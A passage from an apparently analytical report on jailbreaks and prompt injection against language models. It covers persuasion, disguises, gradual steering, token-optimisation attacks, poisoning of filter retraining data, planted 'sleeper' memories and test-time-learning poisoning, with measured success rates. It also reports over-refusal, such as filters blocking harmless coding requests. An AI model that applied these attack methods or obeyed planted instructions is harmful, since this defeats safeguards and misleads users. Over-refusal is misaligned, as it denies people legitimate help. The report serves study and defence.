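| Authority | A famous scientist asks instead of a stranger | 25% | 35% |
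| Scarcity | Time is about to run out | 54% | 63% |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken more trouble to help | 24% | 31% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Some individual rises were much larger. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku's compliance on one steroid went from 6% to 66% when the person asking was a sister rather than a stranger. The article also says that persuasion more than doubled the odds of compliance, but the pooled rates give a factor of about 1.9.

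Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models refused only some of the time, because a model that always refuses or always complies leaves little room to measure a change. The 35.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often these models normally help people make drugs, and we cannot assume that persuasion would add 16 percentage points to a request that models refuse almost every time. The top rating required specific quantities, temperatures or yields, but these details do not establish that a recipe would work.

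The results also can't be used to rank the principles, as Meincke and colleagues warn, because the effect depended heavily on how they worded each prompt. Commitment alone accounted for about a third of the total rise. In the published example of commitment, the model first answers a related question and then receives the forbidden one, so the example is also a short case of gradual steering.

In a preliminary study, persuasion had raised the compliance of GPT-4o mini from 33.4% to 72.1%. The effect was smaller in the newer models, but the earlier study also used an easier request (insulting the user) and a model that did not reason before answering, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. The newer models' reasoning sometimes mentioned the flattery. Meincke and colleagues' best guess about why persuasion works is that models learn human patterns of deference and loyalty from text, and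 that later training rewards them for being cooperative. If that is right, persuasion is a case of competing objectives.

### Disguises, long conversations and examples

A disguise changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning. Attackers have used ciphers, reversed text, pictures made of letters, computer code and languages that are rare in training data. They can also split a request into innocent-looking parts for the model to reassemble. Disguises need relatively few tokens. In the tests by Xu and colleagues on a small Llama model, a code disguise used about 900 tokens per attack, whereas LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000.

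Gradual steering spreads a request over a conversation. Hong and colleagues distinguish attacks in which every message looks harmless by itself from attacks in which each message goes slightly further than the last. In both, the model continues from text that includes its own earlier answers, and a sudden refusal fits that text badly. Xu and colleagues offer another reason why these attacks work: safety training consists mostly of short exchanges, so a long conversation differs from those in which the model learned to refuse. The attacker, or a second model, has to read each answer and adapt the next message.

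Attackers can also fill one prompt with many invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with forbidden requests, then add their own request at the end. Language models readily pick up patterns from examples in their input. Hong and colleagues list this ability, known as in-context learning, among the weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers can hardly remove it, because users depend on it too, for example when they paste in three sample invoices and ask for a fourth.

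### Automated search and transfer from open models

An attacker can use a second language model to write the jailbreak. This model drafts a prompt, reads the target's answer, and revises the prompt until a judge (usually also a model) rates the answer a success. The attacker still needs only to send prompts and see the answers. The resulting prompts are typically readable text, often with some kind of framing, so they get past safety training in the same ways as handwritten jailbreaks. The search takes less human ingenuity but more queries, and the provider may notice the many failed attempts.

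Token optimisation works on a smaller scale and needs more access. The attacker adds a string of tokens, s, to a forbidden request, x, and chooses a short affirmative opening, y. The search then looks for the string that minimises

L(s) = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, s, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

which is the same as making the model as likely as possible to begin with y. With the weights, the attacker can calculate which token replacements are likely to reduce L, test them, keep the best and repeat. The result often looks like gibberish. The search never specifies the harmful answer itself. As Qi and colleagues point out, an affirmative opening is a good enough target because safety training has done so little to the tokens that follow it.

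If the provider reveals token probabilities, an attacker without the weights can try random replacements in the string and keep those that make the desired opening of the answer more likely. A user who sees only answers has to run the search on an open model and hope that the string also works on the closed one. Such transfer is possible because models are trained on similar text and learn to continue it in similar ways, but it isn't guaranteed.

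The transfer test by Xu and colleagues provides little evidence about this route. They wrote prompts against four models, including Claude 3.7, and tried them on three fairly small open models, so they didn't measure transfer to a closed one. LLM-Adaptive did best, working in 43% of transferred attempts, less than half its rate on the original models. Some other methods worked better on the new models than on the original ones, probably because the new models had weaker safety training.

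Their direct tests are more informative. LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of the ten models and at most 5% on the other four, which were all closed. Better training may explain much of that gap, though attackers also had less access to those four. Either way, an optimised string that jailbreaks an open model is weak evidence that a closed model is vulnerable.

### Why a jailbreak teaches the model nothing

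Like other attacks through text, jailbreaks leave the weights unchanged. Safety training makes a forbidden answer very unlikely after a plain request, but not impossible. A jailbreak changes the text before the answer so that the forbidden answer becomes likely. Wei and colleagues therefore distinguish jailbreaks, which get a model to use its abilities in a way its developer tried to prevent, from attacks that cause a model to make mistakes.

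A model can pick up a pattern from a long run of examples in a prompt, but it keeps the pattern only while the examples are in its input. An attacker can also supply facts in a prompt, but only facts the attacker already has. If a model never learned how to make a particular poison, a jailbreak may remove the refusal and get an invented recipe. Removing dangerous material from the data before pretraining therefore offers protection that refusal training cannot.

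Further training, unlike a jailbreak, changes the model's weights. Qi and colleagues trained a safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. Six updates are too few to teach a model much about crime, so they probably gave access to abilities it already had, much as a jailbreak does. But because the weights changed, that copy of the model would keep answering plainly worded harmful requests in every later conversation.

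## How hard is it to jailbreak a current model, and what does the attacker gain?

Most single attempts to jailbreak a leading model now fail, but an attacker who keeps trying still has a fair chance of getting an answer. It is harder to estimate that chance or how useful the answer would be. Published success rates for the same model can differ severalfold because testers disagree about what counts as a success or an attempt.

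### What the judge counts

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports attacks on three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) using 7,826 harmful requests. Another language model wrote the attacks without a human expert. A quick automated scorer flagged 6,840 answers as harmful, and five models from five companies then judged each one. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of the flagged answers, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0%.

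Franco counted an attempt as a success if at least four of the five judges agreed. The table gives the success rates under other rules and pools two attacks used on all three models: tree search, in which the attacking model tries many prompts and develops the promising ones, and persuasion, in which it rewrites the request once and sends it.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
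|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

The choice of rule changes the rate for Opus 4.8 more than sevenfold and also changes which model looks weakest. Fable 5 does best under every rule, so that result seems fairly reliable. Fable 5.1's poor result is less certain because Franco attacked it with a newer model, which may have been better at writing jailbreaks.

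Some judges count an answer as a successful jailbreak because it cheerfully accepts the request, even when nothing useful follows. Others may miss a success because the answer opens with a refusal. Franco read a sample of the answers that all five judges had confirmed and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the material. In one, the model declined to help with emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognise.

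None of the judges checked whether the instructions would work. A fluent answer can contain a mistake that makes the instructions fail and that only an expert would notice. The jailbreak can make such mistakes more likely, because answering in a cipher or while playing a character is harder than answering plainly, so the model may lose some of the ability the attacker wanted. To measure this loss, which a success rate leaves out, a tester would have to give the same tasks to the jailbroken model and to a version without safeguards.

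A model can also have a low attack success rate because it often returns no text. Fable 5 returned some text in only 56.1% of attempts, against 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that received an answer, tree search succeeded against the two models at nearly the same rate, 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from how often it declines to reply. I would not go quite that far, because an empty reply is still a failure for the attacker, and the two models did not answer the same prompts.

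Refusals matter more to honest users than to attackers, because honest users lose answers they should have had. For this reason, Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 hostile prompts, pairs each prompt with a harmless counterpart. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score on the hostile prompts and the worst possible score on the harmless ones.

### A hundred attempts at 2%

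Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has some of the most recent success rates for single attempts. In its November 2026 reports, attempts to get help from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%.

Small rates like these can add up. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

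1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts in an afternoon has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

But real attempts are not independent. Repeated attempts at one request are made against the same model, so successes tend to be concentrated in certain requests, as they were in the injection tests on GPT-6-Luna. If 2% of requests always worked and the rest never did, retrying a failed request would never help. Attackers also learn from each refusal, which improves their chances on later attempts, but a provider that notices the failures may close the account.

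Franco's results show this dependence. The tree search ran for up to three rounds, and the first round produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1, more than half in both cases. If the chance of success had been small and constant in each round, the first would have produced only about a third. Some requests succeeded quickly, and further searching helped much less with the others.

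Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. Gray Swan pays prizes to members of the public who break anonymous models. In totals that seem to cover its contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, got any breaks, and they averaged 133 each. If every message had had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent only 100 would have had about a 94% chance of at least one break. Skill may not explain the whole gap, because some of the people who got no breaks probably gave up after a few messages.

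Gray Swan's 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and Franco's 2.72% for Fable 5 use different definitions of an attempt, so the similar rates don't show that the models are equally safe. Gray Swan counts each message in its contest, while Franco counts a whole tree search as one attempt, however many prompts it contains. Another of Franco's attacks, which rewrites a prompt after each refusal, could send up to 96 prompts and still count as one attempt. Readers can learn little about the attacker's effort from a rate per attempt without knowing how many prompts each attempt used.

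### The price of a universal jailbreak

An attacker whose project needs fifty forbidden answers may get little use from one. That attacker wants a universal jailbreak, a method that works across most forbidden requests in a domain. The American think tank CNAS (2026) gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that people could add to almost any forbidden question.

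*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 attacks guided by experts. It ran them all against four models, with requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons.

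| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Expertise made an enormous difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones.

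The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because FAR.AI used a basic set of public techniques and describes its results as a minimum standard. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The $14,200 is therefore the price of one failed search, and someone with a better method may pay less.

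Even so, the gap between the models matters because an attacker can take a refused request to a model with weaker safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the safety of the whole system depends heavily on the weakest frontier models that people can access. This seems right for requests that any of the four models could answer, but less persuasive for tasks that only the most capable model can do, since switching models would not help the attacker.

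### Filters and attackers who adapt

Much of the protection on the strongest models comes from filters. One such system, Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, is named after the written rules about allowed and forbidden content on which it is based. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in Anthropic's test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts. OpenAI is developing filters that read a model's internal signals while it writes and can stop an answer partway through.

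A filter's errors depend on where the developer sets the boundary. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" around harmful cybersecurity requests, where the filter also blocks requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless or borderline work, but the filter sometimes blocks honest programmers' ordinary debugging. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

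When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the software sends it to the less capable Opus 4.8. In Franco's tests, 9.24% of cybersecurity attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.28% against Fable 5. The fallback may therefore limit what attackers can obtain more than it reduces their chance of getting an answer.

The drop from 86% to 4.4% was measured on a set of prompts, but a real attacker can write new ones after seeing what the filter blocks. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the defences' developers had reported almost complete protection.

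Franco found a similar contrast. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and standard role-play templates, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, while tree search succeeded in 8.52% and 5.02%. Part of this difference must come from the number of prompts, since each disguise got one try and each tree search got many. An attack can also succeed without adapting. Persuasion, which used a single prompt and no feedback, succeeded in 7.63% of attempts on Fable 5.1, up from 0.42% on Fable 5 and close to tree search's 8.75% on Fable 5.1.

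Newer models are not always safer, and a defence that stops one family of attacks may do little against another. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all of them did worse under jailbreak attack than in ordinary use.

### The jailbreak report that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later because the US government had placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The government was responding to a report that researchers at Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5. They had found a way to prompt the model to identify vulnerabilities in software, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit one.

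Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to an Anthropic source, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat without further details. The formal letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

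The seriousness of the jailbreak is disputed. Anthropic first called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. When it later tested the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those results hold, an attacker would have gained almost nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5. But the evidence comes from the company whose product the government had shut down, and the government has not published a case that outsiders could compare with it.

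Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, but gives no figure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access the next day.

### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

In June, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed a five-level scale in July, ranging from informational to critical. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework covers only jailbreaks that get past cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't cover a prompt that produces a recipe for nerve gas.

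Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a framework in which raters score each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The scores combine into a final rating from low to critical.

Suppose a prompt posted on a public forum gets a certain assistant to write a program that finds and disables one brand of office printer. Anyone can use the prompt, but nobody can adapt it to do anything else, and free tools already do the same job equally well.

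| Component | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Printer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | About as capable as the model without safeguards | 0 |
| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt it | Unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign | 0 |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person must steer it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort | 3 |
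| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 3 |

The scores add up to 6 out of 12, but the total is misleading because capability gain limits how low or high the overall rating can be. The printer prompt therefore cannot earn a high rating, however easy it is to find and use. The Forum stresses that a zero does not make a jailbreak harmless. The provider should still handle it through its ordinary security procedures.

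Now suppose that no other tool could disable the printers, and that the jailbroken assistant did it as well as a version without safeguards. Capability gain would rise from 0 to 3 even though the prompt was the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

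This moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor measure of how safe the industry is. If every company's model gave the same dangerous help equally easily, each jailbreak would score zero for capability gain because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. On Anthropic's account of its own tests, the June jailbreak would probably score zero too.

The framework is still a draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

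### Retraining a filter on jailbreaks seen in use

However good a filter is, people will invent jailbreaks it was not trained on. Rapid response, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a method for retraining the filter as new jailbreaks appear. When one gets past the filter, the provider detects it afterwards by checking the model's answers or through human review. A language model then writes several variants, which the provider labels unsafe and adds to the training data for the next version of the filter. Huang and colleagues say that Anthropic uses this method in its stricter safeguards.

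The method also lets strangers put text into the filter's training data. Huang and colleagues tested what an attacker could do this way if they can submit jailbreaks but cannot change the harmless examples or any labels. In principle, ordinary-user access is enough, but the attacker must write jailbreaks that work, and the provider must catch them and choose them for retraining.

The attack is an indirect prompt injection aimed at the provider. Each poisoned jailbreak contains an extra instruction for the model that writes the variants. Anyone who checks the text sees a working jailbreak, because the instruction takes effect only when a model is asked to write variants. That model then produces text the attacker chose, and the provider's software labels that text unsafe.

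Huang and colleagues built a replica of the process, using Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the filter and Google's Gemini models to write variants of jailbreaks. The training set contained 3,000 of these variants and 3,000 harmless messages from real users. The Gemini models wrote about three variants of each jailbreak, so 18 poisoned jailbreaks were enough to supply 1% of the training set.

One version of the attack makes the filter block harmless requests. If the variants are ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filter learns to treat that format as a sign of danger. With 1% poisoning, it blocked 100% of harmless multiple-choice questions. When Huang and colleagues targeted subjects instead, it blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law and 47% of those about high-school biology. On average, it blocked 77.8% of harmless questions across five target subjects, compared with 4.7%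 for other subjects. A narrow attack like this could block requests from one profession, or from every user who mentions a competitor's product, without much effect on the provider's overall figures.

The results for an attack on harmless requests in general are less clear. The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of up to 88% with 1% poisoning, but the detailed results show 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning.

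The other version makes the filter miss harmful requests, which is harder because the attacker can add only examples that the provider will label unsafe. Huang and colleagues took harmless messages that mentioned Harry Potter, removed the references and got the results into the training set as unsafe examples. The filter then seems to learn that Harry Potter is a sign of safety, because similar messages without him are labeled unsafe. With 1% poisoning, it missed 87% of plainly harmful requests that came with a Harry Potter passage, compared with 6% for a filter without poisoning. Using a phrase about an image generator instead raised the miss rate to 96%.

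A poisoned filter affects everyone whose messages pass through it, and the effect lasts until the provider finds the problem and retrains. Huang and colleagues tested only the filter, and the model behind it may still refuse a prompt that gets through. A real provider may also train on far more data than the study used. If the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, a training set a hundred times larger would require about 1,800 accepted jailbreaks instead of 18.

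Providers can also defend the step that writes the variants. Huang and colleagues had another model inspect each jailbreak first, and it missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Replacing Gemini with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, worked better and cut false alarms on professional law from 98% to 0%. However, Huang and colleagues wrote their injections by hand and did not adapt them to SecAlign. They expect that an attacker who adapted them could succeed.

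## When does a prompt's effect outlast the conversation?

A prompt can keep affecting a model after the conversation ends if the software saves something from the prompt. Usually that would be text in the assistant's stored memory, but it could also be a change to the weights if the service trains the model a little on every message. Neither has to wait for the periodic training that produces a provider's next model, so the effect can begin in the next conversation, or even with the next message.

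### Writing, retrieval and use

Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise a food blog, and the page contains hidden text meant for the assistant's memory. The attack first requires the assistant to save a false note, for example that she is allergic to every olive oil except one brand. In some products the model saves notes itself, while in others a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and picks out facts worth keeping.

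Later, when she asks for a salad recipe, the software must retrieve the note. Some products copy every stored note into the model's input, while others select notes that resemble the question or have a second model choose. Finally, the model must use the note by recommending the brand, which it may not do even when the note is in its input.

An attack that fails at any step fails altogether, so its overall chance of success is

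P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved).

With illustrative success rates of 90%, 50% and 50% for the three steps, 22.5% of attempts succeed overall, even though 90% get past the first step.

But the 22% is the chance that the note works in a single later conversation. The note remains, so each further conversation about cooking gives it another chance to work, much as repeated attempts make a jailbreak more likely to succeed.

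### A test of the whole chain

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three steps on current models in May 2026. The attack is an indirect prompt injection aimed at the assistant's memory. They call it sleeper memory poisoning because the planted note does nothing until a relevant question comes up. The attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant, and cannot see the stored memories or the later conversation.

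One language model proposed wordings, and another explained why the unsuccessful ones failed. This search produced a reusable template into which an attacker can insert any false memory. The template was tested on 700 pairs of documents and false memories. Of these, 500 concerned the assistant's answers, such as a preference for a brand, and 200 concerned its actions, such as uploading the user's files to an outside server.

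In the study, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the 500 answer-related memories when it controlled its own memory and 75.0% when a separate program decided what to save. For action-related memories, the shares were 91.5% and 46.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more resistant, saving 64.2% of the answer-related memories and 6.5% of the action-related ones when it controlled its own memory. The wording of the attack also had a large effect. An older method, which disguised the false memory as a user review, worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time for answer-related memories when the model controlled its own memory.

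The table shows how often the whole chain succeeded for one fixed attack when a second model chose which notes to retrieve.

| Model | Answers, related question | Actions, related task | Answers, unrelated question | Actions, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 63% | 1% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 65% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 60% | 0% | 5% |
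| Kimi K2.6 | 69% | 66% | 1% | 3% |

In the first column, GPT-5.5 saved every false memory, the second model retrieved 95% of them, and GPT-5.5 used 61% of those, for an overall rate of 58%. Most of the loss came at the last step. Claude's rate for actions was only 3% because it rarely saved those memories.

The most useful result is the difference between related and unrelated questions. A planted note works when it looks like context that memory is meant to supply, such as a preference or a working habit. The second model also kept most irrelevant notes out of the input. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, ChatGPT instead puts every stored memory in the input. Under that design, GPT-5.5's rate for unrelated tasks rises from 2% to 11%.

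The paper's abstract gives another range, 60–89%. This is the share of related tasks in which a model acted on a planted memory that was already in its input, so it leaves out failures to write or retrieve the memory. The introduction wrongly presents the same figures as retrieval rates.

Memories intended to steal data were among the hardest to plant but the most likely to work once planted. Every model carried out or attempted the theft in at least 44% of tasks when the memory was in its input. Perhaps models are trained to distrust such an instruction in a document but treat the same text as what the user wants when it comes from the user's saved memory. If so, the best time to stop the attack is when the memory is being written.

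These tests ran in reconstructions of the commercial assistants, partly based on leaked system prompts, and the details of the reconstructions affected the results. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22. The live assistants were clearly vulnerable, but the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded and checked only whether the memory was saved, so these results don't estimate how often a typical attack would work.

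### Telling the assistant what not to save

The simplest defence is a warning in the system prompt against saving things because a document says to. A plain warning barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the answer-related memories. Pulipaka and colleagues used automated search to improve the warning, which cut this to 1.2%. Models with the improved warning still saved nearly everything users directly asked them to remember.

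They then let the attacker tune the template against the improved warning. GPT-5.5's rate rose to 15.2% and Kimi's from 6.2% to 64.6%, while Claude's and Gemini's stayed at zero.

Scanning documents before the assistant reads them appeared to work even better. Gemma-4-26B, an open Google model, flagged at least 99.9% of documents with planted instructions and none of the clean ones. But those instructions came from 20 fixed templates, so the result is little evidence of how well scanning would work against an attacker who writes new instructions to evade it.

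The improved warning is based on the rule that the assistant should save something only when the user's own message asks for it. This rule is sensible for documents, but it does not help when someone else wrote the user's message.

### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft (2026) found businesses putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages that, when clicked, open the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Because the text arrives as the user's own message, a model that ranks instructions by source gives it the user's authority.

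Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind (the post's summary says "over 50"). The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, among them health and finance. The method takes little skill because free software generates the buttons. Its promoters advertise it as a way for a website to "build presence in AI memory".

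The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's demonstration ends with a saved memory but uses a fictional website. The post's most alarming example, in which a finance chief commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier, is also invented.

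Microsoft therefore has good evidence that companies use this marketing practice, but very little evidence of its results. The number of companies could well be higher, because the search covered links sent by email and would have missed a button on a web page if nobody had emailed the link. Anyone who has clicked such a link or button can review the assistant's saved memories in its settings and delete any suspicious ones.

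### MINJA and memories that users share

In all these cases the attacker reaches one user's memory at a time. Some assistants built for organisations keep a single memory for everyone, so that a good answer for one employee can serve as an example for the next. An ordinary user of such an assistant can poison the shared memory for colleagues without planting a document.

Dong and colleagues introduced this attack in 2025 as MINJA (Memory Injection Attack). Suppose a hospital's AI assistant looks up patient records and stores each question with its solution. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a plausible statement that A's data is now stored under patient B's number. The assistant looks up B, answers, and stores the exchange as an example of how to handle such questions. The attacker repeats the request with less of the added text each time, so the stored examples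 look more and more harmless. When a nurse later asks about patient A, the software retrieves one of these examples, and the assistant copies its method and returns B's data.

Dong and colleagues claimed that more than 95% of injections succeeded and that more than 70% of attacks achieved their goal on most datasets, according to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026). Sunil and colleagues suspected that these rates depended on the agent's memory being almost empty. They ran a new test on a health-records assistant, with 50 wordings of the attack. The table shows how often the assistant used the wrong patient's data.

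| Honest memories stored beforehand | Memories retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 6–7% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six legitimate entries in memory were enough to stop most attacks, even though only two of them concerned the targeted patient. The software ranked memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one question into another. A legitimate question about patient A was closer to the nurse's question than a poisoned one was, because the poisoned one also contained patient B's number. Doubling the attack prompts from two to four made no real difference. Retrieving more memories helped the attacker, because poisoned ones no longer had to rank near the top to be retrieved.

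Llama's results also show that a high injection rate doesn't guarantee a successful attack. With six honest memories and three retrieved per question, the reported injection rate was about 99%, yet no attack succeeded.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that a real hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to poison, but this is only partly convincing. Their own explanation suggests that protection depends on the number of legitimate entries about each patient, and a newly admitted patient may have none. They also tested only one pair of patients and two models that are now old.

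Their attempt to filter the memory worked poorly. A language model gave each new entry a trust score, and the software stored only entries with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the filter rejected all 23 entries, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, including 54 poisoned ones that all had perfect trust scores.

### Copies of a planted memory

Deleting a note planted in an assistant's memory may not end its effect, because an assistant that acts on the note can store a record of what it did. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) calls this propagation and distinguishes it from persistence, in which the software keeps retrieving the original note. Suppose a false note tells an assistant to forward invoices to a stranger. When the assistant forwards one, its stored summary of the task may repeat the instruction as though it were normal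 practice, and the instruction then stays in memory even if the user deletes the original note.

Yang and colleagues placed one malicious instruction in the data that a tool returned, then had the assistant carry on with ordinary tasks over several sessions. All five of the openly available memory systems they compared were vulnerable, although the attack's success varied substantially between them. Adapting the instruction to a particular system raised the attack's success by about 2% to 31%. The design of the memory therefore matters as well as the choice of model. In support of this, Pulipaka and colleagues found that the share of planted memories stored ranged from 24% to 64% when they changed only the model that decided what to save.

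### Weights that change during a conversation

Unlike stored notes, test-time learning changes the model's weights. The service keeps training the model while people use it, so that it adapts to the material they bring. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, November 2026) examines what happens when an attacker chooses that material.

Their service attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to a model whose main weights stay fixed. The model answers the user's query, and the service then adjusts the adapter to make the text of that query more predictable. If the query consists of tokens x₁ to xₙ, each adjustment aims to reduce

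L = −(1/n) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

The service weights this loss more heavily for queries the model predicts poorly. It trains only on the query, not on the model's answer. The adapter stays in place for the rest of the session, so earlier queries affect how the model answers later ones.

The query itself is the training example, so nobody has to rate anything or supply an example answer. This gives an ordinary user some of the control over training text that normally requires privileged access.

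For each of 100 harmful requests, Feng and colleagues prepared a sequence of 12 queries that began harmlessly and escalated in small steps. The service trained on the first eleven, and the twelfth was the harmful request. Gradual escalation is itself a jailbreak technique, so they also ran every sequence in a matched session with the updates switched off. They tested four open models and had another model judge the final answers.

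| Model | One answer, updates off | One answer, updates on | At least one of ten, updates off | At least one of ten, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, the updates added 13 percentage points to the success rate for one answer and 22.25 points to the rate of at least one success in ten answers. Most of the attacks on the two Qwen models would have succeeded without the updates. The updates made a larger relative difference to the models that resisted the conversation alone.

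Feng and colleagues tested whether training on any text would weaken the models' refusals. They kept the conversation the same but trained the adapter on harmless questions about the same topic, harmful questions about another topic, or unrelated harmless instructions. Most of the increase disappeared in each case, so the effect seems to require training text that is both harmful and close to the final request.

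In another experiment, Feng and colleagues separated the effect of the weights from that of the conversation by giving Qwen3-8B the final request with no conversation before it. The original model produced at least one successful answer in ten tries for 5% of the requests, and the model with the trained adapter did so for 35%. This is the clearest evidence that the weights had changed in the attacker's favour. The change was narrow, though. When they tested each adapter on the other 99 requests, the success rate for a single answer rose only from 1% to 2.1%.

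### Screening queries or watching the weights

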